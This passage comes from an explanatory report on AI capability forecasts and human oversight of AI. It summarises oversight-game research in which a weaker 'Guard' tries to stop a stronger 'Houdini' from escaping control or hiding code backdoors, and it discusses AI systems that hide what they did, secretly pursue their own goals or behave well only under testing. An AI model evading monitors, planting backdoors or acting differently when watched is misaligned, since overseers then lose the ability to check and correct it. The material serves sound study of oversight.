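| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| FutureSearch forecasters | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
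| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2025 forecasts had very wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. He and Jurkovic assumed that the 80% time horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubled about every 4.5 months. At that constant pace, it would have reached a little over two hours by early 2026, while METR's figures for Mythos Preview were three to four hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks since the forecasts, but progress on tests was at least as fast as Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed.

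Several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion (a rapid chain of AIs improving AI) in 2027. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board and speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article calls such short timescales an outlier even among people worried about extreme risks, most of whom expect those risks in a few years.

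In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are going too far. He puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 below 50%, which he presents as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He also warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered months before METR's assessment, so its figures don't show how the panel would have reacted to it. Definitions explain only part of the remaining gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project expects AI to fully automate AI research, including the big-picture task of choosing research directions, decades before the panel expects AI to lead in every office job. The two groups disagree about how quickly skill in one kind of work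 spreads to others, and so about how long a human lead in strategy could last.

### If overseers improve too

The projections hold human ability fixed, but people can use better AI to check the work of the best AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how far this can work by having AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a usually more capable "Houdini" from escaping oversight. They rated each model separately in each role.

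The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance, of winning. They modelled skill at each game as rising in a straight line with general ability across a middle range. A model below that range is too weak to play, and further ability above it makes no difference. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the Guard's line is steeper than Houdini's.

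They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

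Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, but they were no better at hiding them.

The calculation allows for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers have a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to performance in either role.

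| Steps | AI 400 points more capable | AI 800 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |

Adding steps helps until the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Doubling the gap in ability lowers the best result from 58% to 33%. Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fell further when the supervised AI was stronger. Their Guards were AI models from 2025 and the games were simple, so the percentages don't apply to a council. The results do show that overseers can fall behind even if their help improves every year, and that the kind of checking they do makes a great difference.

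The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer is more optimistic. He argues that as AI does more work, its output becomes harder to evaluate, but AI can also put more labour into evaluating it. Each generation only has to supervise a slightly more capable successor, and the steps need not get harder.

Critics reply that small risks add up. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance of preserving it through ten steps is 82%, and through 35 steps about 50%. Clymer's argument also assumes that the first AI is trustworthy, and he acknowledges that whether people can build such an AI is a separate question. For the council, more reviewers would help with leaks and invoices, but having ten times as many AI reviewers would add almost nothing if they all shared the same mistaken view of future rainfall.

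### Losing practice and running out of time

People may also get worse at overseeing AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people keep the skill they need for oversight by doing the work themselves, and that AI is taking that practice away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they had the information to catch the mistake.

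The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

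The study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth is also a short visual task. If planners' judgement of long-range plans declined in the same way, the decline would be much harder to detect, because no one could count the mistakes for decades. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots have. The council's planners could write their own demand forecast every year before seeing the AI's.

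Skilled reviewers still have a limited number of hours. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Spending only roughly tracks the amount of work to review, but if that amount also grew by 62% and reviewing time stayed the same, the share that people could review would fall by 38% in a month. OpenAI has increased some human effort, but it took eight months, from January to September, for documented working weeks on safety and alignment to rise by 77%.

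### Three ways the advantage could end

AI may become better than people at the whole question. An early sign would be AI forecasts that beat those of experienced planners one year ahead, then two, then five. Other signs would be METR's staff finding an AI-designed evaluation useful, or researchers accepting an agent's attempt at a question they had addressed in an unpublished paper. The clearest sign would be human judgement making the AI's answer less accurate. At that point, the council might still be able to check the pieces and catch dishonest or careless work, even if its own opinion of the plan added nothing.

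People could also lose the ability to check the pieces while AI's strategic judgement is still mediocre, as in Christiano's scenario of a system that excels at short tasks and at hiding what it did. To notice this in time, the council could have someone plant errors in the AI's reports every year and record how many its reviewers catch with AI help. If reviewers began to miss kinds of errors they used to catch, they would be losing skill. If they still caught those but missed the mistakes the newest models make, AI's work would be becoming too hard for them to check.

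Finally, people may stop checking AI's advice even if AI doesn't improve. When an adviser is right 95% of the time, nineteen out of twenty checks find nothing wrong, so a reviewer who skips them saves hours and rarely suffers for it. A council that checks everything also takes longer to act than a neighbouring council that doesn't. The signs would be reviewers approving reports faster than they could read them, and almost never overruling the AI even though planted errors still get through. European data protection law already requires more than a token review for some automated decisions, but as the World Economic Forum article notes, a rule can't guarantee that the reviewer can still tell when to intervene.

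The projected dates apply mainly to the first of these endings. The third could begin this year, and it would make the second more likely, because people who stop checking get out of practice.

### When people could safely defer to AI

Greenblatt expects that people will eventually have to hand over many decisions, because checking everything will become too slow. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he sets out what an AI would need before people let it do virtually all the work of building its successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions:

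- It must not be secretly working towards goals of its own.
- It must try to serve people's interests even on large, open-ended tasks where nobody can check the result.
- It must have good judgement in areas with little or no feedback.
- It must be competent at confusing conceptual work, such as anticipating new safety problems.
- It must stay reliable through the equivalent of decades of human work.

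Greenblatt thinks a reasonable target for the AI that people defer to is roughly the level of the best human experts. He would prefer it to be only slightly more capable than necessary, because more capable systems are harder to supervise and more likely to deceive. The first such AI wouldn't have to be perfect, because it could spend much of its effort on making the next one more trustworthy. He guesses that if this process starts well, it has a better than 90% chance of succeeding with as little as a month's lead over outside dangers. He stresses that deferring in a rush would still be hugely risky. People would continue to make decisions about values, such as how to govern the world in the long run.

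Deference can also be partial. If an AI were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until a later AI's judgement deserved trust. The human advantage would only have to last until then.

The difficulty is finding out when that is. Greenblatt proposes testing AI's behaviour on questions that people can check and establishing how well the results carry over to questions they can't. Such tests mean little if the AI behaves well only because it is being tested, so people would have to rule that out separately. Redwood Research also warns against training an AI to do well on the tests. For the council, deferring would mean relying on an AI's advice about the next thirty years because its advice about the next year had been good. Tetlock's data suggest that this would be reasonable for some subjects but not others.
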